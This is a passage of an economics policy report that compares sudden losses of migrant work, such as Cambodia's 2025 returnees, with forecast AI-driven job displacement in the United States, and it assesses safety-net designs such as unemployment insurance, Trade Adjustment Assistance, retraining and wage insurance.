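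The 208,000 figure leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink because nobody replaces the people who leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway, or made to free up money for AI equipment. The monthly figures vary widely, with employers citing AI for a record 38,579 announced cuts in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October. Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in industries affected by AI. Meanwhile, building data centers has raised construction employment 319,000 above its usual trend, though those jobs end when the buildings are finished.

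The clearest losses so far are among people who were not hired. Stanford economists found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with that of similar workers in less exposed jobs. Experienced workers showed no such gap. The economists describe their results as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) compares 34.8 million American job postings with the use of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Firms one standard deviation more exposed to agents had 2.1% lower growth in postings over the next six months and 3.2% lower over nine, with the decline concentrated in non-senior jobs. Both findings resemble what happened to Nepalis in the early months of the Gulf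 war, when people with jobs mostly kept them and people about to start could not.

Forecasts of job loss from AI are much larger. According to Lichtenberg's *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026), Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI eventually to raise productivity by 15% and to displace up to 9% of workers along the way, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3%. Briggs has put the 9% at about 15 million Americans over a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and doubts that new jobs would make up for the loss, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026).

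### How the two kinds of shock compare

The table compares the largest recent reversal with the trade shock that economists usually cite and with forecasts for AI. The figures for the trade shock and for exposure to AI come from *AI versus the China Shock*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organization.

| | Cambodia, 2025 | Chinese imports, US, 1991–2007 | AI, US, forecast |
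|---|---|---|---|
| Workers affected | Nearly 10% of the workforce | About 5% highly exposed, not all of whom lost jobs | Up to 9% displaced (Goldman) |
| Time | A few months | 16 years | A decade (Goldman); 1–5 years for entry-level office jobs (Amodei) |
| Education | Mostly primary school | Mostly high school or less | Mostly a bachelor's degree or more |
| Hardest-hit places | Returnees equal to over a third of one province's population | Ten areas with 5.8 times average exposure | Ten areas with 1.2 times average exposure |
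| Who does the work now | Other workers in Thailand | Workers in China | Software |

If Goldman's 15 million displaced workers were spread evenly over ten years, they would add 1.5 million a year to the roughly 2.5 million American employers already displace. The reversals were far faster. But automation layoffs tend to cluster in recessions. Briggs found that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, held steady while the economy grew and fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research estimating that up to 90% of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of a recession.

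If half of the 15 million lost their jobs during one 18-month recession, AI alone would displace 5 million workers a year, twice the usual rate from all causes. That would still be about 4.5% of workers over the 18 months, which is half the Cambodian share and spread over a much longer time. Among the forecasts here, only one like Amodei's implies job losses as fast as those in a reversal, and only for one group of workers.

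#### The occupation

A reversal shuts one group of workers out of one country. A bricklayer who comes home from Bangkok can still lay bricks in Phnom Penh if there is construction work. If software takes over customer service, a laid-off agent cannot do the same job for another company, so most displaced agents would have to change occupation. They would then push down pay in the occupations they move into, much as returnees did in Mexico and El Salvador.

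The wage formula used for returnees also applies to this second step. If a million former office workers look for jobs in an occupation that employs ten million people, the supply of workers there rises by 10%. With a demand elasticity of 1 and a supply elasticity of 0.5, pay falls by 6.7% (10 ÷ 1.5), assuming employers' demand for those workers stays the same.

Demand for workers may not stay the same. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a paper on developing economies, describes two effects of automation identified by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Machines take over tasks, which reduces demand for workers, but they also raise output and create new tasks, which increases it. When Acemoglu and Restrepo measured the effect of industrial robots on American local labor markets, the reduction was larger than the increase. One more robot per thousand workers cut the share of people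 with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. Over the long run, new work has been plentiful, and most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But that change took eight decades, so it offers little reassurance to someone who loses a job next year.

#### Education, savings and informal work

The people most exposed to AI have much more schooling than most returnees had. The Economic Innovation Group's broadest definition of exposed workers covers those for whom AI could at least halve the time needed for half or more of their tasks. Most of these workers have a bachelor's degree, and 43% are in the top third of earners. The closest migrant cases are therefore Jordan and Portugal, whose returnees were well educated by local standards. In Portugal, some of the harm fell on natives, especially women. Something similar could happen if displaced analysts and programmers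 took administrative jobs that people without degrees would otherwise have had.

Debt made the Cambodian return especially harmful. The average returnee owed about 29 months' pay at the average Cambodian wage. The Australian Institute of International Affairs reports a UN warning that families without remittances would have to sell land to pay creditors, and argues that the loss can harm their children for decades. American office workers usually have more savings and cheaper credit. Many also have a mortgage they can pay only on their current salary, but losing a house would not take away their means of earning a living, as losing land does for a farming family.

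Unemployment insurance also protects American workers, usually for up to 26 weeks. Eligibility depends on past earnings, so it doesn't help graduates who haven't yet been hired. If AI mainly reduces entry-level hiring, the main safety net will not cover many of the people affected, just as official counts of returnees left out would-be migrants who never left.

In Indonesia and Cambodia, many people who lost migrant work took up informal work, which kept unemployment down and hid much of the loss in income. Fewer Americans can fall back on a family plot or a market stall, so job loss in the United States would probably show up more in unemployment and in people leaving the workforce, and less in very low pay. The economic harm might be no greater, but it would be easier to see. In a poorer country that lost office work to AI, most displaced workers would probably move into informal work,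 and the unemployment rate would again understate the harm.

#### Geography

Sudden losses of migrant work hit particular towns because migrants follow their relatives and neighbors. Exposure to AI is spread much more evenly. Economic Innovation Group argues that this makes a shock easier to absorb, because a town does not lose its shops and tax base along with its jobs, and because central banks can respond to a national slump but not to a local one. That is a good argument if the shock is moderate. In a large one, evenly spread exposure also leaves workers fewer places to move to, whereas a Cambodian from the border could look for work in the factories around Phnom Penh.

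When exposure is similar everywhere, the damage is also harder to measure, because a difference-in-differences comparison between places misses anything that hits them all equally. If the most exposed American areas are only 1.2 times as exposed as the average, a serious national loss of jobs might barely show up in such a study. Comparing occupations, as the Stanford economists did, works better.

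#### Public money

When migrants come home, their country loses foreign income, as Cambodia lost most of its remittances in 2025. AI, by contrast, replaces workers by producing the same output more cheaply, so total output should rise. If productivity rises by 15%, as Goldman forecasts, a rich country could in principle compensate everyone who lost a job and still be richer than before.

Whether a government collects enough money to support people who lose work to AI depends on what it taxes. Suppose a country produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages taxed at 30% and 40 to profits taxed at 15%. The government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If AI raises output to 115 but wages fall to 50, profits rise to 65 and the government collects 15 + 9.75 = 24.75. Output has grown by 15% and revenue by only 3%, while more people need help. If 10 of the profit goes to a foreign AI company that pays its taxes elsewhere,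 revenue falls to 23.25, less than before. For a country that buys its AI abroad, the effect on public finances could start to resemble that of a sudden loss of migrant work.

### Do the jobs still exist?

The largest difference is that a migrant's old job usually still exists. Thai building sites still need laborers, and a worker who cannot return to Thailand may find a similar job in Malaysia. When software takes over a kind of work, the people who did it don't have that option. If many returnees recovered by migrating again, their experience would make the outlook for workers displaced by AI seem better than it is.

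Re-migration was less common than this suggests. Mexico had about one new emigrant for every two deportees, but few of Portugal's returnees left again. The South African mines still had jobs when Banda lifted the ban, but other workers had already replaced Malawi's miners. After 2005, other migrant jobs did not make up for the work Filipinos lost, and many Cambodians who hoped to go back to Thailand could not.

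What employers do once the migrants have gone therefore matters, and the evidence is mixed. South Korean employers mostly waited. The country's Employment Permit System brings in workers from 16 Asian countries for low-skilled jobs, three-quarters of them in manufacturing. When the government closed the border in 2020, the number of these workers fell by about 22% over two years. *The Effects of a Sudden Stop in Low-Skilled Immigration* (Lee, Peri and Yang, 2026) tracks about 1,000 manufacturers using surveys from August 2019 and January 2021.

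NBER's *What Happens When the Flow of Immigrant Workers Suddenly Stops?* (2026), a summary of the study, gives the main results:

- Firms that had depended on guest workers were more likely to close. Going from no dependence to full dependence raised the chance of closing by more than 12 percentage points, over twice the usual rate. The effect was concentrated among firms that paid the least.
- The surviving firms kept more of their Korean staff but did not clearly hire new ones. For each guest worker they had lost, they wanted about two more.
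- Korean employees at the firms that had relied most on guest workers earned less, probably because managers moved them to simpler tasks that the migrants used to do.

When Korean firms lost guest workers, they produced less and the guest workers' colleagues lost pay. By contrast, output should hold up when AI replaces workers, and the colleagues who remain may gain. But the Korean study covers less than a year after the border closed, and firms that expected it to reopen had little reason to buy machines.

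A similar loss occurred in the United States between 1929 and 1934, when at least 400,000 Mexicans returned to Mexico. In the counties that lost more of them, American-born workers became less likely to have work and more likely to move down to lower-grade occupations, especially if they were low-skilled or lived in cities.

During the pandemic, local governments in China repeatedly stopped rural migrants from reaching their factories, and employers may have responded by automating. In *COVID-19, Migrants, and Automation in China*, Jiang and Li compared about 2,200 counties using more than 40 million patent records. They found that robotics patents grew sharply in counties that had relied more on migrants, while other patents did not. The growth was concentrated where there were too few local workers to replace the migrants. Migrants had lower incomes and more informal work, a loss Jiang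 and Li estimate at 0.8% of China's GDP in 2020.

Jiang and Li estimate that the supply of migrant labor fell by nearly 60% at the peak of the restrictions, yet the official count fell by only 5.17 million in 2020, less than 2%. The count includes anyone who works away from home for at least six months, so someone stuck at home for ten weeks could still be counted, but that may not explain such a large gap. Jiang and Li also suggest that automation explains why migrants' losses persisted into 2022, when they say the restrictions had ended. But by their own account, Shanghai was locked down for two months that spring, and the policy did not end until 2023, so the restrictions may still have been causing the losses.

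The best-known American case, which also involves machines, is the end of the Bracero program. The program had brought in almost half a million Mexican farmworkers, and the United States closed it at the end of 1964 in the hope of raising Americans' pay. Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had relied on the program to different degrees and detected no effect on farm wages or employment, partly because farmers adopted methods that needed less labor and switched to other crops. Jiang and Li cite this study as a case in which employers did not adopt new technology, but it found that they did.

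So a border closure can lead to automation. Where machines were available and the closure looked permanent, some employers stopped needing the migrants. Korean employers, who expected the migrants back, kept the jobs open. In the first months, it matters little whether a job was lost to a closed border or to a machine, because a family that has lost its wage faces the same bills either way. It matters much more in later years, when some migrants could go abroad again but workers replaced by AI would need a new kind of job.

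### The China shock and ordinary layoffs as rival guides

Fortune (2026) attributes 59.3% of the manufacturing jobs lost between 2001 and 2019 to the China shock, the effect of Chinese imports on American factories. In many towns, displaced workers stayed and stopped looking for work, although economists had expected them to move to growing places and industries.

The Economic Innovation Group argues that AI is likely to do less harm than Chinese import competition did, because it mainly threatens educated, well-paid people in many different places. Among workers in the industries most exposed to Chinese imports, the lowest-paid third lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' earnings over 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The highest-paid third lost almost nothing, because they left for other firms before the mass layoffs. The group expects workers threatened by AI to cope as these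 better-paid factory workers did.

The weak point in this argument is that the better-paid workers coped mostly by using the same skills elsewhere. Imports reduced demand for shoes but not for accounting, so an accountant at a shoe factory could take the same job at a hospital. AI could reduce demand for accountants at both. Education would still help people learn new skills, but past shocks provide less evidence of how much.

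The essay considers the opposite case, in which AI quickly displaces a much larger share of workers. Its broadest measure covers 27% of the workforce. It calls this case unlikely because data centers take time to build and because central banks can do more about a national slump than a local one. Construction time does limit the speed, but perhaps not for long, since companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI in 2026. Lower interest rates can help create jobs in general, but they cannot bring back demand for work that software does more cheaply. The essay concedes that a shock this large would have no precedent and would make comparisons with the China shock pointless. Migrant-labor reversals are most useful in this case, because they are among the few examples of a tenth of a workforce losing its work almost at once.

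The other competing source of evidence is the survey of displaced workers that the US government runs every two years. It covers people who lost a job in the previous three years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them or abolished their position. Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors* reports the January 2026 results, which focus on the 3.3 million displaced people who had held their jobs for at least three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) provides the comparison figures from two years earlier.

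| Workers displaced after three or more years in the job | January 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Had a new job | 65.7% | 66.1% |
| Unemployed | 16.1% | 18.3% |
| Not looking for work | 18.2% | 15.7% |
| Lost the job because the position or shift was abolished | 37.5% | 44% |
| Earned at least as much as before (full-time to full-time only) | 62% | About 49% |

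Nearly two-thirds of the US workers who lost jobs had found work, about the same share as two years earlier, but they were much more likely to earn less than before. Absorption in the United States therefore got worse when judged by pay as well as employment. Cambodia's official figures imply that a higher share of its returning workers, 78%, had jobs by early 2026, but half of those jobs were informal and many paid very little. People with savings or unemployment benefits can turn down such work, so a lower re-employment rate can be a sign of better protection.

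The earlier survey also gives reasons to doubt that people laid off because of AI would find work as readily as the average laid-off worker. In January 2024, 57.9% of people whose position or shift had been abolished had found work, compared with about 70% of those who lost jobs for either of the other reasons. Abolished positions are the category closest to automation, and their share has since risen. Managers and professionals were also less likely to have found work (63.1%) than people from production and transport jobs (73.7%). The managers and professionals may have held out for better offers, but the figures do not support the idea that education alone leads to quick re-employment.

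Among workers who received written notice of the layoff, 67.2% had found work, compared with 64.9% of those who did not, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about the effect of notice, because employers do not give it at random, but there is even less evidence for any of the reversals.

In the first results, workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI have fared somewhat worse than other displaced workers. Goldman's Pierfrancesco Mei found that since 2025 they have taken about a month longer to find a new job and have been roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Returning to full-time work took about five weeks longer for those aged 35 and over and about three weeks longer for younger people. The study counts everyone who lost a job in an exposed occupation, whether or not AI was the reason. In earlier waves of technological change,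 young, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in earnings over ten years as others did.

The two surveys and the first results for workers in AI-exposed jobs come from years when the American economy was growing, so they are a better guide to a gradual transition than to a sudden one. Goldman's estimates for earlier waves include recessions because their data go back to 1979. Yemen's glut of taxis after 1990 shows how quickly the usual fallback jobs fill up when many people need them at once, which the surveys cannot show.

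### Philippine call centers

Outsourced office work is the closest overlap between migrant labor and AI. A call-center agent in Manila earns foreign income as a migrant does, but without leaving home. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Its workforce is more than 20 times the number of entertainers' entries to Japan in 2004. If foreign clients replaced these services with AI, the Philippines would lose the income and the jobs together, as it would in a sudden loss of migrant work. The gains from AI would mostly go to companies abroad.

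This has not happened so far. Call centers and related services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million. According to the column, such totals cannot show the effect of AI on its own, because companies can cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more without AI. The column also cites research in which AI assistance helped customer support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If every call center made that gain and demand stayed the same, the work would need about 220,000 fewer people, a drop of 13%. Employment would grow only if lower prices brought in enough new business.

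The industry's own forecasts depend on the answer to that question. In 2022 its trade association, IBPAP, aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028. It now expects between 1.85 and 2.14 million. Newsbytes.PH's *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push* (2026) gives the corresponding revenue forecasts.

| | 2025 | 2028, slower growth | 2028, faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
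| Revenue | $40.3 billion | $43.3 billion | $50.5 billion |
| Workers | 1.89 million | 1.85 million | 2.14 million |
| Revenue per worker | About $21,300 | About $23,400 | About $23,600 |

Revenue per worker rises by 10 or 11% in both forecasts, so the association is in effect assuming about the same productivity gain in each. The forecasts differ in how much clients buy. The association expects no collapse even in the slower case, but a trade association has reasons to avoid forecasting one. The Philippines' young workforce also needs new jobs each year, so flat employment would be a loss for people who had trained for the work.

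Some of the losses may also be hard to see. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that Philippine companies rarely announce layoffs and can instead put workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without ending their employment. Former employees allege that the outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 people after an American client ended its contract. These workers are in much the same position as the Nepali chef whose hotel in Abu Dhabi stopped paying wages but did not end the job, and neither they nor the chef count as laid off. The article does not link the suspensions to AI, and employment growth had already been slowing relative to revenue since 2023.

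A change in US policy could also close this market. The Straits Times column mentions a bill in Congress to keep call centers in America and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission to bring the work back. Either would resemble Japan's visa change of 2005, except that it would affect jobs done in the Philippines rather than abroad. Clients might delay expanding there before any rule took effect, and if employment then fell, it would be hard to tell how much of the drop came from US policy and how much from AI. The policy could also encourage automation, since an American company that had to bring its calls home would have a strong reason to use software instead of paying American wages. Filipinos who lost those jobs could look for work abroad only in countries that were still admitting them.

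## What should a plan for rapid AI job loss take from these cases?

Governments have to plan for AI job loss without knowing whether it will come quickly, slowly or at all. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reports that experts think the biggest change may be in the tasks people do at work rather than mass unemployment. The migrant cases are most useful for planning for a fast shock, in which a government has to reach millions of people within weeks. That plan should be ready in advance and cost little if the shock never comes.

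### A Cambodia-sized shock in the United States

Cambodia's returnees equaled about a tenth of its workforce, and most came home within three months. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts US unemployment in November 2026 at 6.9 million people, or 4.0%, which implies a labor force of about 172.5 million. A shock of the same relative size would put 17.25 million Americans out of work. Spread evenly over three months, that is 5.75 million a month, or 28 times the number of workers employers displaced in an average month from 2023 to 2025. Unemployment would reach 14% if nobody found a new job or stopped looking for one.

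Suppose the government paid each of them a flat $600 a week. Congress added that amount to every unemployment benefit in the spring of 2020 through the CARES Act, its main pandemic relief law. The cost works out as follows:

1. A payment of $600 a week is $2,600 a month (600 × 52 ÷ 12). Average private-sector pay is about $1,310 a week, so the payment replaces a little under half of it.
2. Once all 17.25 million have lost their jobs, the payments cost about $45 billion a month.
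3. Because the number of recipients builds up over three months, the first six months cost about $200 billion if nobody finds work.

The United States has paid out much more than this before.

| Month | Unemployment benefits paid |
|---|---|
| April 2020 | $48 billion |
| May 2020 | $94 billion |
| June 2020 | $116 billion |
| July 2020 | $110 billion |
| The example, each month after the third | $45 billion |

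The April and May figures come from a think tank brief, CBPP's *CARES Act Measures Strengthening Unemployment Insurance Should Continue While Need Remains*, and the June figure comes from a budget watchdog's summary, CRFB's *CBO Reports Record $863 Billion Deficit in June* (2020). The CBPP brief is unclear about whether the $94 billion covers May alone or April and May together. Only May alone fits CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for July 2020* (2020), which gives the July figure and reports that spending from April to July was $358 billion above the same months of 2019.

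Getting the money to people was harder than finding it. State agencies run unemployment insurance, and many still used computer systems from the 1970s when the pandemic began. In the six states covered by *Unemployment Insurance*, a report from the congressional watchdog GAO, claims from March to May 2020 were 10 to 25 times higher than a year earlier. Some callers in Florida and Wyoming waited eight hours or more. Nationwide, people filed 29.4 million claims in March and April, and states had paid 47% of them by the end of April, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. Some of the unpaid claims came from people who did not qualify or had only just applied. But the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General found that at least 6.2 million workers waited a month or more for pandemic benefits.

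In the example, new claims would arrive at about two-fifths of the 2020 rate, so the states might cope better than they did in 2020. But they are slow even in quiet years. In fiscal 2023 they made 69.1% of first payments within the two or three weeks that federal rules allow, against a standard of 87%, according to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). At the 2023 rate, 5.3 million of the 17.25 million people in the example would get their first payment late. NBC Chicago reported that about half of applicants were not paid on time in the summer of 2020, which would mean more than 8 million people in the example.

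### Design choices and the evidence behind them

Few of the choices below are based on causal studies of the policies themselves. Most of the causal studies measured the harm that followed a reversal, so they help show whom a plan should reach but not whether a particular kind of help would have worked.

| Choice | What the evidence favors | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | First payment within 30 days | Near-causal comparison of American households; causal study in Bangladesh; surveys in Cambodia |
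| Proof | Flat sums, with no test of why the job disappeared | One case (Gulf War claims) and American administrative records |
| Loans | An automatic pause in repayments | Surveys in one country; no study of the relief itself |
| Second earners | Benefits for each person, whatever a spouse earns | Causal study of the harm in Portugal |
| Children | Help with school costs that lasts for years | Causal study of the harm in the Philippines |
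| Childcare | Places for people who are looking for work or training | Surveys only |
| Finding work | Help to reach existing vacancies, then training that employers lead | One case for placement; matched comparisons for training |
| Workers who were not displaced | Support based on low pay | Causal studies of the harm in Mexico and El Salvador |
| Places | Modest, flexible funds | Causal studies of the harm; little evidence on remedies |
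| Measurement | Pay a year later, as well as placements | One case and an American survey |

The inspector general treats a wait of more than 30 days as unacceptable because most household bills come monthly. Bank records from 2020 support a deadline of about that length. JPMorganChase's *Consumption Effects of Unemployment Insurance During the Covid-19 Pandemic* found that households that received benefits soon after losing a job did not cut their spending compared with households still in work. Those that waited two months because of processing delays cut it by 20%. Agencies caused most of the delays, so this is close to a causal comparison. People with high past earnings may also be unable to wait, since the Bangladeshi families who had won visas to Malaysia ran short of food in 2020 too.

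Flat sums are quicker to pay because there is less to check, as the commission that paid people who fled Iraq and Kuwait found. In 2020, according to inspector general figures cited by GAO, states took an average of 25 days after the CARES Act to start paying the flat $600, 38 days to start a new program for the self-employed and others outside the regular system, and 50 days to start paying extra weeks of benefits. This comparison somewhat overstates the flat payment's advantage, because it went to people whose claims the states were already handling and few people needed the extra weeks so early.

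Speed also makes fraud and error easier, and the inspector general calls the pandemic's improper payments historic. The Gulf War commission limited the problem by matching claims against arrival and departure records. American agencies could match claims against the earnings that employers report every quarter, which show whether someone had a job and roughly what it paid. The latest report may be several months old, however. Graduates who have never been hired do not appear in those records, so a plan needs a separate rule for them.

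Loan relief should be automatic, because few Cambodian lenders helped when the central bank only encouraged them to. A government could require lenders to suspend repayments for six months once a state approves the borrower's unemployment claim. Borrowers would still owe the full debt, and small lenders would need cheap credit to get through the pause. The Cambodian case offers no evidence on how well a pause works.

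A plan that helps only people laid off because of AI would miss many others who lose work. In Portugal, native women who had never left the country lost a larger share of their jobs than native men did. When one spouse loses work, the other taking a job is one of the most common and least harmful ways to cope, but the family can then lose benefits that depend on household income. Paying each person separately avoids this, though some of the money then goes to couples who could manage without it.

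In the Philippines, child labor was still rising six years after Japan's visa change, so support for children should outlast the emergency payments. In a rich country, the equivalent is more likely to be students dropping out of college to earn money, which none of the migrant studies measured. The evidence for providing childcare is even weaker. Most returnees in the Cambodian survey had children, and *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) lists a lack of childcare among the barriers to training in the United States. Neither source tests whether providing childcare gets more people into work.

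Workers who keep their jobs can lose pay when others crowd into their occupation, as less-educated Mexican men did after deportations from the United States. Support for people who have lost their jobs does not reach these workers. A higher minimum wage or a tax credit for low earners would reach them, though a higher minimum wage can also reduce employment, as it may have done in Portugal.

Finally, a government should publish what people earn after they find work. Cambodia's count of returnees in work did not include their earnings. State agencies in the United States already hold quarterly earnings records, so they could report how many displaced workers earn at least 90% of their old pay a year later. The January 2026 survey of displaced workers showed a fall in pay that a count of jobs alone would not have shown.

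### What Trade Adjustment Assistance achieved

In 1962 the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which offered extra income, training and help with moving costs only to workers displaced by imports. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a paper from the think tank Equitable Growth written with AI in mind, covers the program's history and the evidence on whether it worked.

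Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and officials certified 1.3 million workers from 1975 to 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in 1981 and 1982. Congress added service workers and wage insurance for older people in 2009, then let the program lapse in 2022.

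Even in good years, TAA reached few of the workers it was meant to help. Chinese imports eliminated up to 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. That average would be less than 1% of the 17.25 million displaced workers in the example. Places that lost jobs received even less help. A fund for counties that had lost jobs to the 1993 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada received under $45 million in total and took more than three years to start paying out.

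Researchers have disagreed about how much the program helped the people it did reach. Equitable Growth summarizes several evaluations, including two by the research firm Mathematica, one by Kara Reynolds and John Palatucci, and two by the economist Benjamin Hyman, the second with Brian Kovak and Adam Leive.

| Evaluation | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematica, 1981 | Recipients and people with ordinary unemployment benefits only | Services did little to reduce losses |
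| Reynolds and Palatucci, 2011 | Recipients and other displaced workers; recipients with and without training | No clear gain overall; training raised the chance of having a job by 10–12 percentage points |
| Mathematica, 2012 | Recipients and similar unemployed people, over four years | Earnings nearly caught up, but total income was lower; net cost to society of $53,802 per participant |
| Hyman, 2018 | Workers whose cases went to lenient or strict officials, over ten years | About $50,000 more in earnings, against roughly $10,000 forgone during training |
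| Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024 (wage insurance) | Workers just above and just below the age limit of 50 | 8–17% more likely to have a job for two years; $18,000 more in earnings over four years |

Hyman's 2018 study is more convincing than the 2012 Mathematica study on the effect of training. People who apply for help may have worse prospects than those who don't, and matching them on age or past pay, as the Mathematica study did, cannot fully correct for that. Hyman compared workers whose cases were reviewed by different officials. Workers do not choose their official, and some officials approve far more cases than others, so this comparison isolates the effect of the help. The Mathematica study also followed people for only four years, during the Great Recession, and much of the gain from training comes later. The gains Hyman found faded over time in states where training was short.

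TAA therefore seems to have helped the people it reached, but it failed as a response to Chinese imports because it reached so few. Much of the delay in approval came from having to prove why a job had disappeared. Equitable Growth recommends a legal deadline for approval and automatic eligibility for people in high-risk occupations. It would also put most of the money into better support for everyone who loses a job, with extra help for people who lose theirs to AI. This priority makes sense because proving AI caused a layoff is probably harder than proving imports did. A factory's customers can show that they switched to a foreign supplier, but a company that cuts its legal staff may be replacing them with AI, cutting costs or both.

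### Placement and retraining

In Cambodia, most vacancies were far from the returnees' homes, and people could not afford to go looking for them. A plan should therefore start by publishing vacancies by place and skill, and should pay for travel and the first weeks' rent for people who take one. These measures are cheap, but the evidence comes from a single case in which nobody measured the effect of job matching. They would also help less if AI removed similar jobs everywhere.

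The evidence on retraining is better, though the results are mixed. Most of it concerns the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal program for job seekers. Jacobs and Canedy studied 23 million periods of participation between 2017 and 2023, comparing people's pay and occupation before and after. About 45% returned to the industry they had left, and 27% to the same occupation. Only about 5% received any training, and most of the rest got help finding a job. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programs had the best results, although their participants may have been more employable to begin with.

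The study makes the program look better than it was because it leaves out people with no earnings afterwards. It also measures automation by how routine an occupation is, which suits older software better than AI. A clerk who becomes a paralegal moves to less routine work but may be just as exposed to AI.

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compares people who trained through WIOA from 2012 to 2024 with similar people who received only job search help. For workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, the gain from training rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the increase came from workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI, and a smaller part came from courses in skills that complement AI. An earlier version found that trainees who aimed for AI-intensive jobs gained 29% less than similar workers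 who took more general training.

These results may not hold for analysts and lawyers. The trainees earned only about $40,000 a year before training, according to the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, and common exposed occupations among them were customer service, cashiering and office work. The results also come from years when few people were training for any given occupation. If millions of people moved into the same less exposed jobs at once, pay there would fall.

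Training is also hard to expand quickly. WIOA gives training vouchers to around 200,000 people a year at a cost of about $500 million, or $2,500 each. That many vouchers would reach just over 1% of the 17 million people displaced in the example. Giving one to everyone would cost about $43 billion, roughly one month of the flat payments, but colleges and employers could not create 17 million good places in a few months. A plan should therefore rely on income support for most people through the first year and expand the best training more slowly.

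### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes recent bills in Congress, many of them about training. Others would pay people directly or tax the AI industry.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a job at lower pay. TAA's version paid workers over 50 up to $10,000, and it seems to have paid for itself because people went back to work and paid taxes sooner. Equitable Growth favors wage insurance for older workers, for whom long courses make less sense, and AI Frontiers lists it among the near-term measures with promising evidence. The main objection is that it gives nothing to people who cannot find a job. In a large shock, it would also encourage displaced workers to crowd into lower-paid occupations faster, which would hold down pay there.

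Automatic triggers extend benefits when unemployment rises, without waiting for Congress. In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden introduced the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act with fellow Democrats Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as co-sponsors. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits would last 52 weeks instead of the usual 26 when the unemployment rate reached 8.5%. The bill would also create a "jobseeker's allowance" for gig workers and others outside the unemployment insurance system. Bennet's office summarized an earlier bill, meant to prepare that system for the next recession, in *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to labor unions,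 supports a stronger safety net for job loss from any cause.

In the example, the trigger would work well because unemployment would pass 8.5% about six weeks after the layoffs began, long before anyone's regular benefits ran out. The trigger would do little in a gradual transition. If AI displaced 15 million people over ten years, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, unemployment might never reach 8.5%, even if many of them needed more than 26 weeks to find work. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. A second trigger, based on how long people in each occupation take to find work, could cover these cases.

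Wyden's bill also includes Transition Wages, up to 26 more weeks of support for people displaced by technology while they retrain. Officials would have to decide whose job technology had taken, a test like the one that held back TAA. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, University of Chicago economist Raghuram Rajan raises the same problem and argues that very generous benefits would force employers to offer higher wages and so create fewer jobs. That risk matters less in the first months of a large shock, when workers have few vacancies to turn down, than in the recovery. The bill's immediate obstacle is that Democrats are in the minority in the Senate.

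Basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would remove the need to test why someone lost a job. Rajan sees generous benefits for all the unemployed as a first step toward it. Paying $2,600 a month to everyone in the American labor force would cost about $450 billion a month, ten times as much as paying only the displaced in the example. According to AI Frontiers, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue for experiments with universal basic capital, which gives people shares in companies instead of a monthly payment. Such shares would take decades to spread widely, so they would not help in a sudden shock.

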